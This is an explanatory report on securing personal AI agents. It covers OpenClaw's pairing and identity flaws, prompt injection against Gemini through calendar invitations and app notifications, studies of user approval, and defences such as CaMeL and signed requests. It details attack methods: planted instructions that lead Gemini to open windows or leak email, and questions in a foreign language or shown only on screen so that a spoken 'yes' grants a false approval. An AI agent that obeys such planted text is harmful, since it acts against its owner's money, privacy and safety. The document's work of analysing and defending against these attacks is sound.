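An agent can apply a stricter rule to some commands only if it can tell which device or account each one came from, and this gets harder as it accepts commands from more places. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, takes commands from chat apps, phones, watches and a web dashboard, and in one research project from camera glasses. It first appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and within weeks it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. Security researchers began examining it just as quickly, and several of the flaws they found let a stranger pass for the owner.

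### The gateway, the chat apps and the nodes

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program on the owner's computer. As Luz explains in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), the gateway authenticates whoever connects, stores the settings and manages the conversations with the agent. Other devices can join it as nodes, which give the agent access to things the gateway's computer may lack, such as a phone's camera, a contact list or the command line of a second computer. Chat apps such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp each connect through their own adapter.

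Suppose the owner sends the agent the message "pay Lee's invoice" on Telegram. The Telegram adapter checks whether the sender is on a list of approved people and passes the message to the gateway. The agent's language model then decides which tools to use.

A lot depends on the adapter's check because, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. By default, the agent can also run programs on the gateway's computer and on nodes without asking for approval. In most failures, according to the same page, somebody simply messaged the agent and it did what they asked. OpenClaw therefore advises deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated. It also advises against sharing a gateway among people who don't trust each other.

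### How senders and devices get approval

In most chat apps, OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a code and doesn't process their message until the owner approves them. According to ClawCentral's *Pairing*, a copy of OpenClaw's instructions from spring 2026, the code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and at most three requests per chat service can be pending at once. The owner approves one particular account, which makes this more specific than the pairing mode of earbuds, where any nearby device can connect.

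OpenClaw's *Security* mentions exceptions for a few workplace chat services, where membership of the workspace is enough. Approved people can also bring in text from others. OpenClaw's *Access control* describes a default under which the model receives quoted and earlier messages as they are, even from people who are not on the list, although those people can't use slash commands.

Devices go through two approvals, as OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes:

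1. A new device asks to connect. The request expires after five minutes if nobody approves it.
2. Once the owner has admitted the device, it declares what it can do, for example take photos or run programs.
3. The gateway compares this declaration with what the owner has already approved. Anything new becomes a second request, and the gateway blocks those abilities until the owner accepts it.
4. If the device later declares more abilities, the owner has to approve the additions. The earlier ones keep working in the meantime.

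Approving a node that can run programs requires administrator rights on the gateway, while approving an ordinary node requires lower privileges. This separates the decision to let a device connect from the decision about what it may do, which Bluetooth pairing usually combines.

An administrator can create a setup link that works once and expires after ten minutes. Using the link approves both the device and its first set of abilities in one step, including running programs if the device offers that. I think this is reasonable for someone adding their own second computer, as long as they know how much the link grants.

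### Phones and watches as command channels

A phone pairs with the gateway by scanning a code that the gateway displays. OpenClaw's *iOS app* recommends full access, which is the default on the setup page and includes administrative control of the gateway. If the connection is unencrypted, OpenClaw automatically gives the phone limited access, which omits that control. OpenClaw's *Android app* describes the same arrangement. Someone who gets hold of an unlocked phone with full access could therefore change the gateway's settings as well as send commands to the agent.

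The owner can also start a live conversation by saying "Start live voice with OpenClaw" to Siri. The iPhone may require the owner to unlock it first, and OpenClaw's shortcut does not bypass this requirement.

An Apple Watch can reach the agent in two ways. The wearer can dictate a message for the iPhone to pass on, or the watch can connect directly using its own credentials, which are secrets that prove its right to connect. For conversation, its credential allows only reading and talking. Because the watch has separate credentials, the owner can remove it without disconnecting the phone. Watches running Google's Wear OS reach the agent only through the phone and never receive the gateway's credentials, so a lost one holds no gateway secret to steal.

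The narrow credential stops the watch from changing the gateway's settings, but it does little to limit what the wearer can ask the agent to do. A stranger wearing the owner's watch could presumably ask the agent to pay Lee's invoice, and the agent would use its own access to the bank. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, since a device with few rights can direct an agent that has many.

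A command from a phone can arrive long after the owner wrote it. If the owner writes a message without a connection, the iPhone app keeps it for up to 48 hours and sends it when the gateway is available again. The app prevents duplicates when it retries, and it sets the destination at the start, so opening another chat later doesn't redirect a message from the watch. But a command to pay Lee could arrive a day after the owner gave up waiting and paid by hand. Before making a payment, an agent should probably check the command's age and ask the owner to confirm it if it is more than a few minutes old.

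Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling a home, also lets people command their own server from a phone. Home Assistant's *Assist on Android* explains how to open its assistant, Assist, with a gesture or a long button press and then speak. Assist also works from a Wear OS watch. Someone with several servers can choose one from a menu or create a separate shortcut for each, which Home Assistant suggests for people who help run someone else's home. With such a menu, an authorized person using an authorized phone can still select the wrong server and turn off the heating in the wrong house. OpenClaw's app also lets an owner switch between gateways, so in both systems the person needs to see which server will receive the command.

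### Camera glasses and a borrowed credential

OpenClaw's own documentation covers phones and watches. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a phone app that connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to the agent. The app streams sound and about one camera image per second to a Google Gemini model, which processes the audio directly instead of transcribing it first. When the model infers that the wearer wants something done, it generates a short description of the task. The app sends this description to the gateway with a bearer token, a secret that grants access to anyone who has it.

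The gateway therefore receives a sentence composed by a model and a token supplied by the app. The token is evidence that the request came from the app, but it doesn't establish who spoke. The sentence doesn't show whether its content came from the wearer, a bystander or text captured by the camera. Lampson and colleagues would want a record in which the app quotes the model, which quotes a voice, but here the record identifies only the app.

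People find such glasses useful. In a laboratory study by Liu and colleagues, 12 participants completed tasks 13% to 37% faster with them than with glasses that could not act or an agent that could not see, although the difference was not significant for the shopping task. Four of the researchers also used the system in daily life, though they are not typical users because they built it. Of their 555 interactions, 19% concerned shopping and 14% communication, so a fair share could have involved spending money or sending something to another person.

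### Display names as identity

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, against OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the affected part of the system. The gateway's connections accounted for 121 and the chat channels for 119, together just over half.

Most chat services give each account a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. Several OpenClaw chat adapters mistakenly accepted either one when they checked the list of approved senders. In Nextcloud Talk, a chat service for organisations, an owner who had approved "alice" would also have admitted anyone who changed their display name to "alice".

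Telegram's usernames caused a slower version of the problem. Only one account can hold a username at a time, but its holder can give it up and somebody else can then claim it. An entry that was correct when the owner wrote it could later let in a stranger, even if nobody changed the list.

OpenClaw's tests had confirmed that approval by Telegram username worked. Since the fix, the same test passes only if the adapter rejects the message. As with Fast Pair, the developers had checked that the right person could get in, but they relied on a username, which can change, to prove who that person was.

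Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed an earlier set of 35 advisories in detail and attributed 13 of them to changeable names. Ten others involved adapters that did not properly verify that a message came from the chat service, and the remaining 12 involved leaked credentials or unfiltered content. They still describe changeable names as the single recurring cause behind the 119 advisories.

Simply removing the names from the check would have locked out people whom owners had approved by username, so OpenClaw supplied a tool that replaces each Telegram username with the account's permanent number. This keeps old lists working, though a username that had already passed to someone else would presumably be converted to the new holder's number. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single identity check shared by every adapter would have prevented all 13 flaws.

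Even a permanent identifier only shows which account sent a message. If someone else is using the owner's unlocked phone, the message "pay Lee's invoice" still arrives from the owner's number.

### ClawJacked

The most widely reported flaw was in the gateway. In February 2026, researchers at Oasis Security found that a website could take control of a visitor's OpenClaw agent. They called the flaw ClawJacked.

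By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. OpenClaw's developers trusted these local connections because they normally come from the owner's own tools, such as the dashboard or a companion app. But a web browser also runs on that computer, and it executes code from every site the owner visits. Browsers let such code open a certain type of connection to programs on the same machine. When a site's code did this, the gateway treated the connection as the owner's because it was local.

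This was serious because the gateway made two exceptions for connections from the same computer. It did not limit or record wrong password guesses, and it approved new devices without asking anyone. In Oasis Security's laboratory, a web page guessed hundreds of passwords per second. After finding the right one, it registered as a trusted device with administrator rights and exchanged messages with the agent, with nothing to alert the owner.

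Luz calls the agent "trivially vulnerable" to any website its user visits. OpenClaw's maintainers, in a notice reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), call the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the owner has to open a malicious page and the password has to be guessable. The maintainers are right about the conditions, and a gateway protected by a long random token instead of a password would have withstood the guessing. But opening a malicious page is a common accident, and most passwords that people invent can be guessed at that speed.

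OpenClaw released a fix in less than 24 hours. The fix was version 2026.2.25, released on 26 February (The Hacker News, 2026). Owners still had to install it themselves.

### Two more ways past the gateway

OpenClaw had fixed another flaw slightly earlier, in version 2026.2.2. Devices that connect to the gateway normally have to prove their identity. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the gateway skipped this proof if the connection came with a token, before checking that the token was valid. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable gateway could potentially get the rights to command the agent without a paired device or any action by the owner.

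The third flaw came to light in June. It affected gateways that other machines on a network could reach, or whose dashboard several people opened with a shared token. OSV's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) describes how an attacker could make a connection look local while pairing through the dashboard, and so obtain a lasting credential with administrator rights. The attacker already needed some access, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) states that the flaw did not expose gateways to anyone on the internet. The flaw let someone with temporary access keep it, so a guest who had been given the shared token, for instance, could have kept control after the owner changed it. Corgea's *OpenClaw* adds that the new credential could keep working until the owner removed the paired device. Version 2026.5.22 fixed the flaw.

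ClawJacked and this third flaw share an error, which the notation of Lampson and colleagues makes precise. Let L be a connection from the gateway's own computer and U the owner. The gateway relied on

L ⇒ U,

the premise that local connections speak for the owner. In ClawJacked, L really was local, but the premise was false because a website's code could use L too. In the June flaw, the request did not even have to come from L, since an attacker could imitate the signs by which the gateway recognised it. Better detection of local connections would have prevented only the second attack. CVE-2026-28472 involved no such premise about location. There, the gateway treated the presence of a credential as if it had verified it.

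### What the repairs cost

The limit on password guesses now applies to web pages on the same computer. OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* specifies a five-minute lockout after ten failures in 60 seconds. At 300 guesses per second, trying a list of 100,000 passwords takes less than six minutes. At ten guesses every five minutes, it takes about five weeks, and the page would have to stay open throughout. Other local programs remain exempt so that the owner's own command-line tools are not locked out. A malicious local program could therefore still guess freely, though it could probably do plenty of harm without OpenClaw.

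The gateway still approves many local devices automatically. OpenClaw does this for convenience and because it assumes that anyone who can use the owner's account on that computer is the owner. Some tools create a new device key every time they run, so without automatic approval the owner would have to approve each run. Owners can turn automatic approval off, which OpenClaw suggests for a Mac that several people use. The gateway now requires explicit approval if a connection looks local but shows signs that another machine forwarded it.

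OpenClaw can use a public key to check devices elsewhere on a private network. The gateway logs in to the new device over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote access, and reads the device's identity. It approves the request only if the device's public key matches the one in the request, so another machine on the same network would fail. The method works only where the owner has already set up remote login, and it doesn't help if an intruder is using the owner's account on that device.

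Setup codes expire quickly, which limits the damage if somebody copies one. Requests for new abilities also used to expire, after five minutes, but OpenClaw now keeps them until the owner decides or they become obsolete. An owner who is asleep no longer misses a request, but one from last week may still be waiting after the owner has forgotten what prompted it. In the Mac app, "Approve All" applies only to the requests on display, which reduces the risk of hastily approving one that arrives a moment later.

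To shut out an intruder, the owner has to revoke every credential the intruder may have obtained. Changing the gateway password excludes people who know only the old one, but not a paired device, which has its own token. Cancelling the setup link doesn't remove a device that has already used it. The owner has to go through the list of paired devices and delete any they don't recognise. Removing a node cancels its approval as a node and disconnects it immediately.

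Microsoft's security researchers recommend a more drastic restriction. According to The Hacker News, they consider OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer and advise anyone testing it to use an isolated machine, with separate accounts and no sensitive data. An agent set up this way couldn't pay Lee from the owner's main bank account. The owner could give it a separate account holding 900 euros, which would also be the most the owner could lose to a false command.

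## Google Gemini and approvals the user did not understand

The OpenClaw flaws let strangers pass for the owner. In 2025, a security researcher found a different failure in Google's Gemini assistant. The user said "yes" live, on their own phone, but Gemini treated it as the answer to a question the user had not understood or never heard. Checking the voice or the device would not have helped, because both were genuine.

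### Calendar invitations that opened windows

The discovery grew out of earlier work on prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) studied Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Gemini could read the user's calendar and email, and on a phone it could also operate lights, a boiler and motorised windows.

The researchers put instructions into the title of a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation along with the real appointments. When the recipient then thanked Gemini, it opened the apartment's windows. Other invitations and emails made it switch on the boiler, delete an appointment, stream video of the user over Zoom or send the subjects of emails to an outside server.

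Google had tried to prevent this by dividing the work among specialised agents under a coordinating model. The calendar agent could not start the agent that controls the home. But the coordinating model was another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because it read whatever the calendar agent returned, including the false instructions, and had permission to start any of the other agents.

An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. A setting controls whether an invitation appears in the calendar without the user's consent, and Nassi and colleagues assumed that most people keep the default. They ran all their experiments on their own accounts.

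### How serious the threats were

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats by impact and likelihood. The impact is the worst of four effects: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. For nearly all the threats this gives

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

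which is just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". They rated four threats as critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and a worm that spreads by email.

The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The difference may arise because the results table shows the Zoom attack with two delivery routes, and counting each route separately gives 11 of 15, or 73%. More importantly, the researchers did not demonstrate all 14 threats. They inferred phishing and the worm from their other results, and took disinformation from someone else's earlier work.

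They did not test payments. On their scale, a loss of 900 euros is near the boundary between moderate and severe financial damage, so a false payment of Lee's invoice would rate as high or very high.

The researchers estimated that a combination of defences, including user confirmation, would lower the likelihood to 7/6, or about 1.17, and leave no threat above medium risk. This assumes that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. The estimate is fragile because a likelihood of 1.2 or more no longer counts as "unlikely". If one of the six scores were a point higher, the most damaging threats would return to high risk.

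### Google's first response

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published in June, describes five defences. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise malicious instructions, filter incoming content. Gemini also receives reminders to keep to the user's task, removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm risky actions and tells them when it has blocked something. In Google's example of a confirmation, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events before asking whether to go ahead.

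Google called the attacks theoretical in a statement printed in the researchers' paper, although the researchers had filmed the windows opening. Google also said it had broadly introduced confirmations for risky operations that involve personal data, several applications or device control.

This fix was sensible, because a user who says "thanks" has not agreed to open a window. But attackers now needed something that looked like the user's agreement.

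### A "yes" to the wrong question

One of the three researchers, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, later tested the new defences. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), which SafeBreach published on 3 June, describes how he got past them with text in notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Gemini can read notifications aloud, so anyone who can send the user a message can put text into the conversation.

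Gemini now refused every attempt to tie a hidden action to a later "yes" or "thanks". It did open the window if it had first asked whether the user wanted it opened and the user had agreed. Yair inferred that the safeguard compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output to check whether "yes" made sense as permission.

The flaw let an incoming message influence that output. In one demonstration, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked something harmless in English. A user who knows no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and answer the second. In another, the question about the window appeared on the screen but Gemini did not read it aloud, so someone only listening heard a different question. In both cases, answering "yes" opened the window. SafeBreach filmed demonstrations but did not report how often unsuspecting people would answer this way.

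The false approvals also triggered functions that the calendar attacks had not. Gemini stored a wrong name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Yair suspected that Google guarded these functions more strictly. If so, the user's apparent agreement was enough to pass the stricter check too.

Voice makes this kind of deception easier. Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, which encourages a quick reply, and a driver cannot look at the screen to see what else is there. Yair also got Gemini to announce fake messages attributed to a real contact. A user wearing earbuds might hear that a contact named Lee has changed banks, then intentionally approve a payment without realizing that the account is wrong.

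SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that the researchers found no evidence of real-world attacks, and that Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Such a change reaches users much faster than the firmware updates for earbuds.

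The classifier addresses the source of the problem only when it recognises malicious text. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may then warn the user and leave out some or all of the content. SafeBreach mentions no change to how Gemini matches a reply to a question. If Gemini still matches them the same way, a message that gets past the classifier could still produce a false approval.

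Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left. He counts user confirmation among the deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. A fixed rule can guarantee that Gemini asks before it acts, but it can't guarantee that the user takes in the question.

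### What a sound approval needs

When the user says "yes" to the question they hear, the safeguard records it as a "yes" to the question it finds in the conversation. This is correct only if the two questions are the same, and nothing in Gemini established that they were. The meaning of a bare "yes" depends entirely on the words before it, and outsiders could write some of those words.

An approval that avoids this has to meet four conditions:

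1. Trusted software composes the question. It takes the details from the action that is about to run, and no email, notification or language model can alter the wording.
2. The question names the action and its parameters, for example "Pay 900 euros to Lee, account ending 4417?"
3. The user perceives all of it, in a language they understand. If part of the question appears only on a screen, a spoken answer from someone who is not looking at it does not count.
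4. The answer applies to that action only. The software accepts one reply to one question within a short time, and asks again if the payee or the amount changes. A cryptographic signature can enforce this.

The first condition matters because people rarely suspect their own agent. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made it look careful. The researchers found that an effective warning has to interrupt the work and be easy to check.

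A question can meet all four conditions and still omit what the user most needs to know. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse.

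Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
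| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is less certain that the last screen worked better than the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at home, where unsafe requests are rare and nobody has asked them to act as reviewers.

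For Lee's invoice, a statement of the consequence could read, "This account number comes from today's email. It differs from the account you paid in March." The software can show this only if it has both pieces of information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply such statements. It detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so a screen that reports no problem would sometimes be wrong.

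### Approvals through earbuds and speakers

Amazon's Alexa faced a similar problem when it began accepting spoken consent for sharing personal data with other companies' applications. The application explains why it wants the data, Alexa lists the data, and the user answers "I approve" or "no". Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, criticised this design for making it less clear whether Alexa or an application is speaking. The eight seconds in the title are the time the user has to reply.

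The same researchers then asked experts from universities, companies and the public sector what spoken consent should require (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023, *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*). The experts agreed that the platform should ask its own questions in a distinct voice and that the user should give a clear affirmative statement. They also wanted the platform to explain how to withdraw consent.

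Requiring the user to say "I approve" would have made SafeBreach's attack harder, because that is an odd reply to a question such as "are you still there?". Requiring "Approve 900 euros to Lee" would be better still, because the reply states what the user is approving and the software can compare it with the pending payment.

A distinct voice helps only if the agent cannot use it to read out other people's text. It also doesn't protect against a stranger who has connected to the earbuds, as WhisperPair allowed, because the stranger can play any voice to the wearer.

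Speech is also a poor way to confirm details. Few people could check a 22-character account number by ear, especially in traffic. If the wearer has already saved Lee's account, the agent can ask about "Lee's usual account", which the wearer can judge by ear. For a new account, the agent should hold the payment until the wearer can look at the phone. An invoice can nearly always wait an hour, so the delay does little harm.

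### People who approve by habit

All this assumes that the user considers the question, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt was replaced by the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

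Anthropic used these results to argue for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own 900 euros. The fall over a session is still hard to dismiss. The testers also added little as a second line of defence, refusing only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through.

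Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative commercial agents offer to constant prompts is often review by a language model, and that users have little or no control over this review.

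*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. For example, ten approved invoices from Lee are weak evidence that the wearer wants the agent to pay the eleventh without asking.

Letting users write their own rules in advance has not worked well either. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with individual approvals and automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the rules written by the 113 participants blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the agent's task. People explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked.

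Asking for approval less often is more promising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a restricted environment where an agent can work without asking, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The agent would still have to ask before making a bank transfer, which takes effect outside any sandbox, but the wearer would have answered far fewer trivial questions by then.

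People do seem to engage with some questions: Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but a plan also describes an outcome they can judge. An agent could search the mailbox and prepare the transfer without interrupting the user, then ask once, on the phone's screen, for approval to send the 900 euros to the account shown.

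## Tracking the source of instructions inside an agent

An agent can warn the wearer that an account number comes from today's email only if its software has recorded the number's source. The language model that drives the agent cannot keep that record reliably, because it reads the wearer's command and Lee's invoice as parts of one text. Some researchers train models to give different sources different weight. Others use provenance tracking, in which ordinary software outside the model records the source of each instruction or value and checks that record before a tool acts.

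### Why a model cannot verify a label by reading it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each step, the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the wearer's request and any tool results into one sequence. It adds labels, such as a marker that opens the user's turn, to show where each part begins. The labels are tokens too, and the model processes them with the same calculations as the rest of the text.

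The model has learned that certain wording in certain positions usually comes from the user, but it has no separate record of who wrote each sentence. An outsider can therefore imitate a label. Software can remove exact copies of the real markers from an email, but it can't remove every sentence that merely sounds like the user wrote it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states this limit as a theorem. If trusted instructions and outside content reach the model in a single stream, and the system identifies commands using only the content and the model's own calculations, then an attacker can write text that the system has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. The paper only sketches the proof. A classifier that learns from text draws a boundary between commands and data, and an attacker can choose text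 that falls on the wrong side of it.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "above zero" includes one in a billion. Bhattarai and Vu do not claim that every agent will fall to an attack. They worry about attackers who find a weakness by trying repeatedly. If one false invoice in a hundred deceives an agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

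1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

To guarantee the separation between commands and data, they argue, trusted software outside the model has to identify the source of a text before the agent acts. It must do this by the channel the text came through, never by its wording, and nothing it classes as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command separately from the name a customer types, so the database never has to determine whether the name contains a command. A second language model that screens for attacks does not meet these requirements if it reads the same mixed text.

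In the Trinity design, the model proposes actions from a fixed list, and a program without a language model allows or denies each one. Its designers set three targets for such a system: no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a loss of less than 10% in completed tasks. They report no test. Other groups have tested designs of this type and found it hard to meet all three targets at once.

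### Training models to rank sources

The alternative is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, which *CARI* (2026) summarises as training models to put privileged instructions ahead of untrusted text. The developer's rules usually rank highest, followed by the user's requests and then anything a tool returns. A model that has learned the ranking should report a payment instruction in Lee's email rather than follow it. Nobody has to write rules for each tool, and the agent should still be able to do nearly all its useful work.

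The evidence for such training is mixed. SecAlign, a related method, trains a model to prefer the user's request to an instruction planted in outside data. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. With SecAlign, attackers succeeded in 3.46% of attempts. Without attacks, the agent completed 88.66% of its tasks, the highest share among the seven defences compared.

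*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a worse result. Every configuration resisted the existing attacks selected for the study, even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. But newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time both without a defence and with SecAlign. Judging by the round percentages, there were probably about 40 new cases, so a single case would change the result by 2.5 points. The two configurations may also have used different underlying models. The study still shows that a perfect score on familiar attacks is weak evidence about new ones. *CARI* adds that attackers who adapt to a defence may get past it even if it withstood a fixed set of attacks.

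A trained ranking also fails if the labels are wrong, as they were with the tampered speech recogniser of Krčo and colleagues. Training reduces the number of attacks that other checks must catch, but it should not be the only check on a transfer of 900 euros.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes its parts. For Lee's invoice, they would work as follows:

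1. A privileged model reads the wearer's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the fact in a fixed format. This model cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with a tag that records its source and the permitted uses.
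5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("Lee", "invoice")
amount  = extract(email, "amount due")
account = saved_account("Lee")
pay(account, amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. It can still change the value of "amount". If the program also took the account number from the email, the attacker could change that too, and only the tags and the policy could stop the attack.

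CaMeL stopped most attacks in two studies. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on the new cases from 17.5% to 2.5%. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks in AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

Papers disagree about how much useful work an agent can still do under CaMeL. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But *The Devil is in the Context* measured 27.5% utility, and Sequeira and Iqbal, who tested CaMeL as a competitor to their own system, measured 31.0%. *The Devil is in the Context* also found that a filter called PromptArmor kept 90% utility but let 7.5% of attacks through.

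One explanation is that the privileged model has to write its program before it receives any tool's output, so it needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format and that CaMeL's developers added it for their own tests. A test without these additions would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

How well CaMeL works also depends on the task. It fails on "Do what Lee asks in the email" because a model can't plan the task without reading the email. This failure is partly intentional, since the user has let an outsider decide what the agent should do. "Pay Lee's invoice" suits CaMeL much better because all four steps are known in advance.

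The policy still has to decide whether an amount from an email is acceptable. Tallam and Miller describe CaMeL's default as refusing any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, which would block payment of even a legitimate invoice. They propose stricter approval for transfers and looser rules for harmless actions. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, asks the user to confirm a value that appears only in a tool's result. In one example, one confirmation was enough to finish the task, but the simulated user always knew the right answer.

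Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL also doesn't inspect what the agent tells the user. A false email could lead the agent to report that Lee has changed banks. If the wearer believes this and reads out the new account number, CaMeL treats the number as trusted because it now comes from the user.

### Signing every request between agents and tools

CaMeL protects one agent's plan. In a company, several agents and tools may pass requests to each other, and any of them could alter a request or invent one. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, address this with signatures:

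1. Each agent and tool registers and receives its own pair of keys.
2. The agent signs every request, using σ = Sign(K, A ‖ P), where K is its private key, A is the arguments and P identifies the policy that applies.
3. A checkpoint at the tool verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy, and checks whether the policy allows the request.
4. The tool signs its result. A later step can require this as proof that the earlier step took place.

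Numbering the requests prevents replays. When several policies set limits, the strictest one applies. If the company allows payments up to 1,000 euros and the wearer's department allows 500, the limit is 500 and the payment to Lee fails. No later request in the chain can raise that limit.

The design also covers prompts. As Rajagopalan and Rao explain in *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), every instruction that an agent derives from the original request carries a copy of that request and a signed link to the instruction before it. An optional language model can compare a late step with the original request to check whether the work has drifted.

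In 174 test cases covering 11 types of attack, the system blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. The cases included reconstructions of two real attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on software that connects agents to GitHub. The signature checks took less than a millisecond. These results are good, but Rajagopalan and Rao chose the cases themselves, and Rajagopalan works for the company behind the platform. The lack of false alarms on these cases is also weaker evidence of usefulness than the completion rate on a benchmark of everyday tasks.

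The signatures do less against prompt injection than the results may suggest. An agent deceived by Lee's email still holds its own key, so it would sign the false payment correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a deceived agent asks to read a credentials file. Its signature is valid, and the tool rejects the request only because a policy forbids files with that kind of name.

A payment policy would similarly need to specify in advance which accounts the agent may pay. Rajagopalan and Rao say policy writing is their system's biggest limitation, since the system enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. They also concede that the system doesn't verify intent or prevent misuse of a legitimate permission.

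### Agent-Sentry learns what normal work looks like

Agent-Sentry, the system that Sequeira and Iqbal compared with CaMeL, needs no handwritten policies. It learns from records of earlier runs how an agent normally works. For each argument of a tool call, it records a name, a value, the sources and how the agent obtained the value. The account in Lee's payment might have the entry

(account, …4417, {saved payees}, verbatim).

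These entries link the tool calls into a graph of sources. Before an action, up to three checks use the graph:

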